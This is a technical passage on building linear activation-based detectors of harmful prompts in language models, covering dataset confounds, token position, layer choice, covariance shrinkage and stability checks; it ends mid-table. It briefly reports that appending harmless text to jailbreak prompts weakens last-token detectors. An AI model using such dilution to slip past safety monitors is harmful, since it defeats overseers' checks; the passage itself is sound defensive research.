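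Pairing AdvBench with Alpaca is convenient, but any average difference between the sources goes into the mean difference $\delta$, whether or not it concerns harm. Take the harmful prompt "Write a tutorial on how to break into a parked car". A benign prompt such as "Name three primary colours" differs from it in length, form, topic and harm. "Write a tutorial on how to wash a parked car" matches it in length and form. "Write a tutorial on how to stop thieves breaking into a parked car" also matches it in topic and shares most of its words. If a direction separates many pairs like this last one, little besides harm can explain the separation.

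Maruyama and Pace showed how much unmatched prompts can raise a direction's score. They fitted mean-difference directions at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, using harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and benign ones from Alpaca. The directions already had an AUROC of around 0.9 on held-out prompts from the same sources near the start of training, when the weights are almost random and the model cannot yet have learned a concept of harm.

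They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. Early in training, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories of harm, but it stayed near its ceiling for violence and privacy. At initialisation, it fell to about chance only on test sets from Wang and colleagues (2025), in which each benign prompt keeps the sentence structure of a harmful one but replaces the harmful content. When the benign prompts were paraphrases with a different structure, AUROC was again high early in training. Harmful and benign prompts therefore need to match in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. The experiment also suggests a quick way to check any prompt set. Fitting a direction on a copy of the model with random weights shows what AUROC is possible without knowledge of harm.

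Matched pairs take a lot of work to write. Adding some harmless look-alikes to the benign fitting set takes less work, but it is only a partial remedy. Alarming vocabulary then varies within the benign class, so the Fisher correction can reduce its weight. The look-alikes used for fitting can't also be used for testing, and preferably nothing else from their source should be either.

### The full stop

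Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation mark. A classifier that checks only for a final mark separates these two standard sources with an AUROC above 0.99, about as well as the study's best fitted directions, which average 0.992 with the marks removed. An AUROC of 0.99 on AdvBench and Alpaca is therefore no evidence, on its own, that a direction tracks anything more than punctuation.

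A final punctuation mark would have an especially direct effect on a method that reads the last token of each prompt, because that token would be a full stop for AdvBench and a word for Alpaca. To avoid this, Llorente-Saguer strips any final full stop, comma, semicolon, colon, exclamation mark or question mark from every prompt before running the model.

Testing on prompts from other sources would have exposed the problem, but fresh prompts from the same two sources would not, because they have the same marks. The HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts in the study had no final punctuation, so a detector that relied only on the full stop would miss all 300 of them. On the study's full evaluation set, it would catch only the 370 AdvBench prompts out of 670 harmful ones, for an AUROC of about 0.78.

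The confound would be equally strong if only the benign prompts ended with the punctuation mark. Anyone reusing these datasets should count the final marks in their own copies. Stripping the marks still leaves other differences of form, such as length and opening word.

### Three sets of prompts

Llorente-Saguer divides the prompts as follows, and holds three of the five sources out of both fitting and layer selection.

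| Source | Class | Fitting | Layer selection | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful | 100 | 50 | 370 |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Alpaca | Benign | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| XSTest | Benign | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Layer selection needs its own prompts, separate from those used for fitting and evaluation. A Fisher direction with little or no shrinkage can separate 200 fitting prompts perfectly at almost any layer, so scores on those prompts don't help identify the best layer. The models in this study have 16 to 26 layers, so choosing the layer on the evaluation prompts would mean reporting the highest of that many noisy scores, which is usually too high.

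Holding out whole datasets guards against quirks of a source, such as the full stop. In this study, the average AUROC against Alpaca was about 0.03 lower for HarmBench and JailbreakBench than for AdvBench. But datasets with different names can share a source. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak, which both draw on the same chat logs. When they restricted the test to 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with the training set and used attack strategies absent from it, their detector's F1 on OLMo2-7B, another open model, fell from 98.4 to 95.7.

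### How many prompts to fit on

A mean difference needs few prompts. Llorente-Saguer refitted it on five random subsamples at each of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 prompts per class and averaged the results over 12 models. AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR both levelled off near 50 prompts per class.

The algebra makes this plausible. The expected squared error in $\delta$ is the total within-class variance multiplied by $1/n_H + 1/n_B$, so it halves each time the number of prompts in each class doubles. Once the error is small compared with $\delta$, adding prompts barely changes the direction.

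The same study also fits a "soft-AUC" direction by starting from the mean difference and adjusting it with gradient ascent on a smoothed AUROC. This direction was still improving at 100 prompts per class, where its TPR at 1% FPR was 0.093 higher than the mean difference's.

Mohammad and Bayazıt needed more data. With Llama-3.1-8B, their detector's F1 on WildGuardMix rose from 79.6 with 100 training samples to 84.1 with 1,000 and 85.9 with 10,000. This may be because their method estimates a covariance matrix as well as the means, or because WildGuardMix prompts are more varied than AdvBench's blunt instructions. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

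### Which token to read

At a given layer, the method can use the last token's activation, the first token's, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens.

The last token is the easiest position to justify because only its activation can depend on the entire prompt. A mean over token positions also includes activations from before the harmful part, which cannot depend on it.

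Mohammad and Bayazıt compared three of these options in their detector, HERALD. HERALD fits a Fisher direction at every layer, scores a prompt along each one, and summarises the sequence of scores in seven numbers. A very small neural network uses these numbers to classify the prompt. The table gives average F1.

| Activations used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
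| Mean over tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Last token, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The bottom row is a control that uses random directions instead of fitted ones, and even these get high F1 scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the last token scores 9.1 points above the control, the mean 6.9 and the first token 3.4. The first-token result is also somewhat suspect, because any real information in that activation is about how prompts open, and a detector should not be able to judge harm from an opening word.

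If a classifier reads only the last token, an attacker can weaken it by appending text to the prompt. When Mohammad and Bayazıt appended harmless text to jailbreak prompts, F1 on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 tokens and to 81.5 with 200.

A maximum over tokens should be harder to dilute in this way, because it keeps a large value from anywhere in the prompt. But adding tokens can raise a coordinate's maximum and never lower it, so the pooled vector depends on prompt length and can differ between the classes just because their prompts differ in length. The maximum also depends on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream. For example, two tokens with activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the maximum $(1,1)$. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, take the maximum there and rotate back, we get $(1,0)$ instead. The mean is $(0.5,0.5)$ with or without the rotation.

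### With or without the chat template

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers around each message. With the template, the last token of the input is the marker just before the model's reply instead of whatever word ends the prompt. This removes one source of noise, because the last token is then the same for every prompt and any difference between activations there must come from the context. Marks and Tegmark get the same advantage by reading activations at the full stop that ends each of their true and false statements.

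Llorente-Saguer tested the template on four small instruction-tuned models, one each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The averages below are for the soft-AUC direction.

| Activation | AUROC, raw prompt | AUROC, chat template | TPR at 1% FPR, raw prompt | TPR at 1% FPR, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.693 | 0.908 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.813 | not reported |

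For the last token, the template raises TPR at 1% FPR by 0.215, with gains between 0.140 and 0.301 on individual models. The last token beats the maximum only when the template is present. The plain mean difference also improves, from an average AUROC of 0.977 on these four models with the maximum over raw prompts to 0.991 with the last token of the template.

Even so, the study uses the maximum over raw prompts for its main results. It compares chat models with base models, which have no chat training or template, so the same extraction protocol has to work for both.

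The position with the best detection score may not be the best place to look for harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template, a few positions later. At each position, in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they computed the mean activation of harmful prompts that the model refused and the mean activation of harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which mean was closer to each prompt that the model had handled wrongly. Harmful prompts that the model had answered were mostly closer to the harmful mean at the last instruction token, but closer to the harmless mean at the last template token. Harmless prompts that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern.

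Removing the template's closing tokens also cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench prompts from 96% to 59%. A direction fitted at the last template token may therefore be largely a refusal direction. It scores well on blunt prompts because the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, but it could miss harmful prompts that the model is about to answer, which are the ones a detector most needs to catch.

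The last instruction token inside the template is the better-supported choice for a detector meant to work independently of refusal. It comes at the end of the request, before the tokens where refusal dominates. This token varies between prompts, so the prompts used for fitting need endings that don't differ systematically between the classes. Whatever the choice, the detector must read activations in the same way as during fitting. Even on the same templated prompts, the directions for the maximum and for the last token are about 73 degrees apart.

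### Choosing a layer

For each model and extraction protocol, Llorente-Saguer keeps the layer at which the mean difference has the highest AUROC on the selection prompts. With the maximum over raw prompts, the selected layer was 5 or 6 of 16 in the Llama-3.2 models, 19 of 26 in Gemma-3 and 22 of 24 in Qwen2.5, so the best relative depth does not carry over between families. Maruyama and Pace chose layer 15 in the finished Olmo model and used it for all 39 stages of training, which keeps the stages comparable but may favour the late ones.

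In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. In Qwen2.5, it was below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, but was back to 0.975 at layer 22 in the chat model. Someone who had chosen a middle layer in advance would have concluded that Qwen2.5 barely represents harm.

The dip probably comes more from taking the maximum over tokens than from the model's middle layers. With the last token of the same chat model, the best layers were both inside the dip: layer 14 for raw prompts (AUROC 0.977) and layer 12 for the template (AUROC 0.991). The evidence for the dip is also not entirely consistent, since in another of the study's experiments the maximum over tokens on raw prompts gave an AUROC of 0.968 at layer 12.

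Selection can also go wrong when many layers have high AUROCs. With 50 prompts per class, an AUROC of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.02. Layers tested on the same prompts share part of this error, but small differences in AUROC between them are still unreliable.

For the Qwen3.5 chat model, the procedure picked layer 22, where the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.964 and a TPR of 0.64 at 1% FPR. In a separate comparison, the study fitted the same model at layer 10 and got about 0.987 and 0.82, so the procedure had picked a clearly worse layer. The 100 selection prompts all came from AdvBench and Alpaca, which are easy to tell apart at most depths. A larger selection set that includes look-alikes, from a source not used in the evaluation, would probably rank the layers better.

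### One direction per layer

HERALD avoids choosing a single layer by keeping a direction for every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the directions take up about 262 kilobytes. HERALD computes seven numbers from the per-layer scores, including the final score, the total rise from the first layer to the last, and the depth at which the score first passes a threshold.

Using all layers instead of the best single layer raised F1 modestly, from 85.5 to 86.3 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.3 and 0.8 points on the other two models. Keeping only the eight best layers recovered about half of the gain on Llama-3.1-8B and more than half on the other two. One direction is therefore a reasonable default if the selection prompts are good enough to find the right layer. If they aren't, using a small set of layers reduces the risk of a poor choice and adds little computation.

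### Scaling activations to unit length

An activation's dot product with a direction $w$ depends on the activation's length as well as its direction. The activations $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$ point the same way, but their dot products with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ are 2.6 and 5.2. If we divide each activation by its length first, both dot products are 0.82. Normalising helps when length mostly reflects things unrelated to harm, but it loses information when harm itself changes the length.

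Mohammad and Bayazıt measured the effect in HERALD:

| Scaled to unit length | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Directions only | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Directions and activations | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The full gain is 1.8 to 2.3 points of F1, although the paper's text gives 1.3 to 1.8. A detector with a single direction would not get all of this gain. Rescaling one direction multiplies every score by the same number, which leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged, so the improvement in the middle row can only come from making scores comparable across layers. Normalising the activations adds another 1.2 to 1.5 points. This step can also change the ranking at a single layer, but the experiment did not test that case.

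Llorente-Saguer's results for Qwen2.5 suggest that normalisation may sometimes matter much more. Llorente-Saguer also fits a score based on the angle between an activation and a direction, which ignores the activation's length. In layers 2 to 20, AUROC fell below 0.80 for the ordinary projection but stayed above 0.95 for the angle-based score. The angle-based score used a direction from a different fitting procedure, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

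Activations should be normalised before fitting as well as before scoring. Dividing each activation by its length changes the class means and the scatter matrix, so the direction that maximises Fisher's criterion is generally different for raw and normalised activations. HERALD, as Mohammad and Bayazıt describe it, computes its directions from raw activations and normalises only when scoring.

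## Inverting the scatter matrix with fewer prompts than dimensions

The Fisher direction is $S_W^{-1}\delta$, but with 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, $S_W$ has no inverse. Any practical version of the method has to replace $S_W$ with an invertible matrix, and different replacements give different directions.

### Why there is no inverse

The 100 deviations within a class add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the other 99. The deviations from both classes therefore span at most 198 dimensions, so $S_W$ has rank at most 198. Along the other 3,898 dimensions, the fitting prompts within each class don't vary, so $S_W$ maps every vector there to zero and has no inverse.

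The scatter matrix has no inverse with fewer than 4,098 prompts, and an inverse computed from just that many would still be very poor. Bartz (2016), in *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage*, explains that when a covariance matrix is estimated from too few samples, its large eigenvalues (the variances along the directions of greatest spread) are systematically too large and its small ones too small. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the Marchenko-Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, predicts that the variances estimated from 200 prompts will be roughly 13 to 31 along 198 directions and zero along the rest. Inversion weights each direction by the reciprocal of its estimated variance, so directions whose variance is underestimated get too much weight.

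The damage is greatest when the number of prompts is close to the number of dimensions, because some of the estimated variances are then tiny but not zero. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces this observation through decades of work on linear classifiers. As the number of features grows, the error falls, then rises until there are as many features as training examples, and then falls again. Without regularisation, a direction fitted on 4,100 prompts could be worse than one fitted on 1,000.

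### Perfect separation from any labels

Fisher's criterion divides by the within-class variance of the scores, so a direction along which that variance is zero makes it infinite. Such directions are easy to find. Let the columns of $V$ be an orthonormal basis for the span of the within-class deviations, and remove from $\delta$ everything inside that span:

$$w_0 = (I - VV^\top)\,\delta .$$

$w_0$ is orthogonal to every fitting prompt's deviation from its class mean, so all 100 harmful prompts get the same score, $w_0\cdot m_{\text{harm}}$, and all 100 benign prompts get $w_0\cdot m_{\text{benign}}$. The harmful score is higher by $\lVert w_0\rVert^2$, so the AUROC on the fitting prompts is 1. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this complete data piling. Of the unit-length directions with this property, $w_0/\lVert w_0\rVert$ puts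 the two piles furthest apart.

Even if we assigned the labels by coin toss, $w_0$ would separate the two classes perfectly, as long as no activation is an exact combination of the others. If the activations are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and the classes don't differ, the piles will be about $8.8\sigma$ apart on the fitting prompts, but the AUROC on new prompts will be 0.5. If the class means are $3\sigma$ apart, the separation on the fitting prompts looks just as good, and the AUROC on new prompts is about 0.74, compared with 0.98 for the best possible direction.

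### The pseudo-inverse

Many numerical libraries offer a pseudo-inverse for matrices without an inverse. It inverts the matrix where that is possible and returns zero elsewhere. If $v_k$ are the 198 directions in which $\Sigma$ has a positive variance $e_k$, the result is

$$w_+ = \Sigma^{+}\delta = \sum_{k=1}^{198} \frac{v_k\cdot\delta}{e_k}\,v_k .$$

The pseudo-inverse direction lies in the span of the deviations and $w_0$ is orthogonal to that span, so the two are perpendicular, even though both look like natural extensions of Fisher's formula. The pseudo-inverse ignores any class difference in the 3,898 dimensions where the fitting prompts happen not to vary. Among the remaining dimensions, it gives the most weight to those with the smallest variances, which are the least reliably estimated.

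When the matrix is singular, the choice of covariance also matters. Within-class and total covariance give the same Fisher direction when both are invertible, but the pseudo-inverse of the total covariance gives $w_0$, while the pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance gives $w_+$. Names in the literature don't reliably distinguish the two. The "pseudo-Fisher" discriminant in the history by Loog and colleagues is equivalent to minimum-norm regression, which gives $w_0$, while *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) applies the pseudo-inverse to the within-class matrix.

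Girard (2009), in *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis*, proves that the within-class version fails. For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and with more dimensions $d$ than samples $n$, the expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least

$$\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{d}}\right)\frac{\sqrt{J}}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-5J/8},$$

where $J$ is the maximum of Fisher's criterion. This holds even if we know the true mean difference and estimate only the covariance. For 200 prompts, 4,096 dimensions and $J=1$, the best possible error rate is 31% and the pseudo-inverse adds at least 8 percentage points. At $J=5$ the guaranteed loss is only 1.5 points, because the bound is weak for well-separated classes. But it never vanishes while $n/d$ stays below some fixed number less than one, so collecting more prompts doesn't help if the models grow at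 the same rate.

A second result of Girard's covers the opposite case, in which we know the true covariance and estimate only the means. It also gives a lower bound, again about 8 points for $J=1$. A better estimate of the covariance is therefore not enough. Full whitening weights all 4,096 directions equally, including the thousands in which the measured mean difference is only sampling noise.

### Ridge

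The simplest repair adds the same amount $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta .$$

The matrix is invertible for any positive $\lambda$. (Anyone who adds the constant to the scatter matrix $S_W$ instead of the covariance $\Sigma = S_W/n$ has to use $n\lambda$ to get the same direction.) Sadeghi and Becker write the solution in a form that makes its effect visible. Up to scale,

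$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; \sum_k \frac{\lambda}{e_k+\lambda}\,(v_k\cdot\delta)\,v_k \;+\; (I-VV^\top)\,\delta .$$

Ridge keeps a fraction $\lambda/(e_k+\lambda)$ of the class difference $\delta$ along each direction of variance $e_k$, and all of it along directions in which the fitting prompts don't vary. If $\lambda$ is 1, a direction with a variance of 99 keeps 1% of its part of $\delta$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, only the part of $\delta$ along the directions without variance remains, which is $w_0$. As $\lambda$ grows, all the fractions approach one and the result approaches the mean difference. With 200 prompts, neither limit is the Fisher direction that we would compute from the true covariance.

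The size of $\lambda$ means little by itself. Sadeghi and Becker measure it in units of the average variance per dimension,

$$\tau = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since $\tau$ is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, a ridge of $\lambda = 0.01$ is a substantial correction in Llama, equal to the average variance, but in Gemma it is around two millionths of the average variance, which is hardly any regularisation at all. Copying the value from one model's code to another's would silently change the method.

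They tried 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$ on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Detection was best at or near $\lambda=\tau$ in all six cases, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. So $\tau$ is a sensible first guess for harmfulness, although they didn't test harm and fitted on roughly 1,000 to 2,900 labelled texts. With 200 prompts the estimates are noisier, so the best $\lambda$ may well be higher.

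### From the Fisher direction to the mean difference

The earlier example had $\delta=(3,1)$ and variances of 9 and 0.25, so $\tau = 4.625$. For $\lambda = 0.1\tau \approx 0.46$, the weights are $3/(9+0.46) = 0.32$ and $1/(0.25+0.46) = 1.40$. The same calculation with other values of $\lambda$ gives the rest of the family.

| $\lambda/\tau$ | Vertical weight ÷ horizontal weight | Angle to mean difference | AUROC |
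|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | 12 | 67° | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 59° | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 25° | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 3° | 0.79 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0.33 | 0° | 0.78 |

At $\lambda=\tau$ the direction has already moved most of the way to the mean difference. Each increase in $\lambda$ in the table lowers AUROC because the example uses the true means and variances, so there is no estimation error for shrinkage to reduce.

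### When heavy correction hurts

The benefit is clearest when the classes differ along a direction in which activations also vary a lot within each class. This could easily happen with harm. If harmful prompts range from petty theft to mass poisoning and the model represents severity along one direction, that direction would both separate the classes and have large within-class variance.

Suppose the classes differ by 6 along a single axis with variance 9, and the other 4,095 axes have variance 0.25 and no class difference. The best possible AUROC is 0.92. We estimate the means from 100 prompts per class and, to isolate the effect, use the true covariance. The estimated mean difference has a small random error on each of the low-variance axes. Whitening divides the real difference by 9 and these errors by 0.25, which makes the errors 36 times larger relative to the real difference.

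| $\lambda/\tau$ | AUROC on new prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 (full correction) | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0.92 |

Opposite settings of $\lambda$ work best in the two tables, because the high-variance direction that the correction removes is mostly a nuisance in the first and the signal in the second. We can't tell from the fitting prompts alone which case applies, so we have to choose $\lambda$ by its AUROC on other labelled prompts. If we also use those prompts to select the layer, a short grid such as $0.1\tau$, $\tau$ and $10\tau$ limits how much of the winning score is due to luck.

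### Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf proposed a formula that sets the amount of shrinkage from the data, without a search. It mixes the estimated covariance with a sphere of the same total variance:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\tau I .$$

Dividing by $1-\alpha$ shows that this gives the same direction as ridge with $\lambda = \tau\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. An equal mix, $\alpha = 0.5$, corresponds to $\lambda=\tau$. Ledoit-Wolf is therefore a rule for choosing a point in the ridge family. With $x_i$ the deviation of prompt $i$ from its class mean, the rule is

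$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\tfrac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \lVert x_ix_i^\top-\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma-\tau I\rVert_F^2}\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator estimates the sampling error in $\Sigma$, and the denominator measures how far $\Sigma$ is from a sphere. Noisy estimates and nearly spherical ones get more shrinkage.

The rule minimises the expected error in the covariance matrix rather than maximising the separation between classes. As Bartz points out, high-variance directions dominate this error, so the rule can leave large relative errors in the low-variance directions, which the inverse amplifies.

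We can estimate how much this matters using the effective number of dimensions, $d_{\text{eff}} = (\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance. It equals $d$ when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all the variance lies along a single direction. For Gaussian data with $d_{\text{eff}}$ much smaller than $d$, the rule gives roughly $\lambda \approx \tau\,(d_{\text{eff}}+1)/n$. With 200 prompts and 20 effective dimensions, that is about $0.1\tau$, a tenth of the value that worked best for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

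Bartz favours correcting each eigenvalue separately by measuring the variance along each estimated direction on held-out data. This beat the other covariance estimators in the comparison on two real datasets. Leaving out one sample at a time worked badly because removing a single point can change the estimated directions completely. Larger held-out folds avoid this problem.

### Diagonal covariance and principal components

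A diagonal estimate keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all the correlations to zero, so each weight is $w_j = \delta_j/\sigma_j^2$. It has only 4,096 variances to estimate, while the full matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The diagonal estimate is invertible as long as every coordinate varies.

The weakness of the diagonal estimate is that it depends on the coordinate axes. In the example with variances 9 and 0.25, the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the estimate gives exactly the Fisher direction. In the earlier example, where topic varied along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and harm along $(1, 0)$, the whole gain in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.99 came from the correlation between coordinates. The diagonal estimate discards that correlation, so it gives $(1, 0)$, the same as the mean difference, and the AUROC stays at 0.86.

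Girard also drops every coordinate whose class difference, in standard deviations, is below $\sqrt{2\log d/n}$, or 0.29 in our case. If only $S$ coordinates carry a class difference, the excess error then falls in proportion to $S\log d/n$. But the residual stream has no privileged axes, so there is little reason to expect the difference between harmful and harmless prompts to be confined to a few coordinates.

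Principal components reduce the number of dimensions before inverting. We keep the $r$ directions of greatest within-class variance, with $r$ well below 198, and apply Fisher's formula inside them:

$$w_r = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{v_k\cdot\delta}{e_k}\,v_k .$$

With $r=198$ this is the pseudo-inverse again. A smaller $r$ avoids the unreliable small variances but discards any class difference that lies along a low-variance direction. In the example with variances 9 and 0.25, keeping one component leaves only the horizontal coordinate and gives an AUROC of 0.76, slightly worse than with no correction. Ridge is usually safer because it never removes a direction entirely.

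### The comparison in HERALD

Mohammad and Bayazıt tried four of these estimators inside HERALD. The table gives average F1. Its last row comes from a separate experiment in the same study, and the last column is for Llama-3.1-8B with 100 training samples.

| Estimator | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
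| Ridge, $\lambda=0.01$ | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit-Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | not reported |

The raw inverse scores well below the 77.2 that random directions achieve on Llama. Rounding errors turn a singular matrix's zero eigenvalues into tiny numbers, and inverting these produces huge, meaningless weights. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the failure to having far more dimensions than samples. That fits the 100-sample column but not the others, because their full training set has more than 10,000 samples for 4,096 dimensions. Low-precision arithmetic or nearly dependent coordinates may have contributed in those columns.

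The differences among the estimators that work are small. Ledoit-Wolf scores 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than ridge, less than the 0.5 that Mohammad and Bayazıt treat as statistically significant. It scores only 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than the mean difference, and the diagonal estimate does slightly worse than no correction. However, HERALD is not a sensitive test of the estimators, because it combines scores from every layer and does fairly well even with random directions.

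In Mohammad and Bayazıt's table, ridge beats Ledoit-Wolf by 2.1 points with 100 samples, although they credit Ledoit-Wolf with a particular advantage at this sample size in the text. Ledoit-Wolf may do worse because it shrinks too little. If they added the 0.01 to the covariance, it would be close to $\tau$ in the middle layers of Llama, judging by Sadeghi and Becker's measurement. This is a single comparison on one model, so it justifies trying both but not preferring ridge in general.

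### A fitting procedure

1. **Centre by class.** Convert the activations to at least 32-bit precision, compute the two class means and $\delta$, and subtract from each activation the mean of its own class. Stack the deviations as the rows of an $n\times d$ matrix $X$, so that $\Sigma = X^\top X/n$. Subtracting the overall mean instead would give the total covariance, which leads to the same direction under ridge but with a different $\tau$.

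2. **Shrink.** Compute $\tau$ as the sum of the squared entries of $X$ divided by $nd$. Start from $\lambda=\tau$ and compare a few multiples on the selection prompts.

3. **Solve the linear system.** Find the $w$ that satisfies $(\Sigma+\lambda I)\,w=\delta$ with a linear solver, which is faster and more accurate than forming the inverse and multiplying by it. With fewer prompts than dimensions, there is no need to build the $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix either, because
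$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\delta - X^\top\left(XX^\top + n\lambda I\right)^{-1}X\delta\right],$$
and the system inside the brackets is only $200\times200$.

4. **Normalise.** Divide $w$ by its length.

5. **Fix the sign.** Check that $w\cdot\delta$ is positive, so that harmful prompts score higher. The formula in step 3 guarantees this if $\delta$ is the harmful mean minus the benign one. An eigenvalue solver may return the direction with either sign.

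6. **Set the threshold on fresh data.** Score benign prompts that played no part in fitting or selection, and place the threshold at the false-positive rate that the application can accept. For a rate of 1% with 1,000 such prompts, it goes at the tenth-highest score. Even then the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, and fresh prompts from the wrong source would make it less certain still.

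### Scores on the fitting prompts

The last step needs fresh data because the direction fits the accidents of the prompts that produced it. Shrinkage reduces this effect without removing it, and even the mean difference suffers from it. If the two classes have identical distributions, the mean-difference direction still has a criterion on its own fitting prompts of about

$$J \approx d_{\text{eff}}\left(\frac{1}{n_H}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right).$$

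With 100 prompts per class and 50 effective dimensions, $J$ is 1 and the AUROC on the fitting prompts is 0.76, although the true AUROC is 0.5. A threshold halfway between the two fitting means would be similarly misleading. To measure how much the AUROC is inflated for a real set of activations, we can shuffle the labels, refit and score the same prompts. Any AUROC above 0.5 then comes from fitting noise.

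The inflation also affects any classifier trained on the scores. HERALD trains its small neural network on scores from the same prompts it used to fit its directions, so the network learns from classes that look further apart than they will be in use. This does not inflate the reported F1, which is measured on test prompts, but it may lower it, especially with 100 samples. Cross-fitting avoids the problem by fitting the directions on four fifths of the prompts, scoring the remaining fifth, and rotating until every prompt has a score from directions fitted without it. Sadeghi and Becker do this with two folds for one of their probes.

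### Stability across splits

A direction that changes completely when we replace the prompts is mostly noise, so we can check for noise by fitting the direction twice on different prompts and comparing the results. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted HERALD's directions on five random 80/20 splits of their data and found average cosines above 0.97 at every reported layer in four models. They call the splits independent and conclude that the directions reflect real structure rather than sampling noise.

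The splits are far from independent. Two random selections of 80% of the same prompts have about 80% of their members in common, so they also share most of their sampling noise. For the plain mean difference we can work out the consequence. If the classes did not differ at all and $\delta$ were pure noise, the expected cosine between two such splits would still be about 0.8. In general, an observed cosine $c$ corresponds to

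$$c_{\text{separate}} \approx 1 - 5\,(1-c)$$

for two training sets of the same size with no prompts in common. A cosine of 0.97 becomes 0.85. Mohammad and Bayazıt's lowest value, 0.972 in an early layer of Qwen3-8B, becomes 0.86, and their highest, 0.994, becomes 0.97. The correction is only approximate for a Fisher direction, whose covariance estimate also depends on the shared prompts. The directions do seem reasonably stable, but less so than the published figures suggest, and directions fitted on 200 prompts would be less stable than ones fitted on HERALD's much larger training set.

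A better check is to split the prompts into two halves with no overlap and fit a direction on each. The cosine $c$ between the two directions somewhat understates the stability of the final fit, because each direction uses only half the data. For the mean difference, $2c/(1+c)$ estimates the cosine between directions fitted on two separate training sets of the full size, so a $c$ of 0.6 corresponds to 0.75.

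Cosine can also exaggerate the disagreement between two directions. If they differ only along axes where activations barely vary, they will rank prompts almost identically, even when the angle between them is large. Girard shows that, apart from a term for a misplaced threshold, the excess error grows with the square of a different angle. The cosine of that angle is the correlation between the two directions' scores within a class. A more relevant measure of stability for a detector is therefore the correlation between the two half-sample directions' scores on fresh prompts, calculated separately for harmful and benign prompts.

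## Measuring how well the direction detects harmful prompts

A stable direction can still be a poor detector, so it also needs a test on new prompts with known labels. The test should measure how many harmful prompts the detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and how much whitening helps. In small models, a single unwhitened direction catches 70 to 80% of harmful prompts on average while flagging 1% of benign ones. The benefit of whitening is much less certain. In two studies with the same training data and benchmarks, it raised F1 by less than one point in one and by four to ten points in the other.

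### One direction in twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer tested directions on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters each, covering the base, chat and abliterated versions of four model families. The table shows the average results over these models. The activation is the maximum over the tokens of the raw prompt.

| Direction | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Harmful prompts missed (of 670) |
|---|---|---|---|
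| Random | 0.64 | 0.03 | about 650 |
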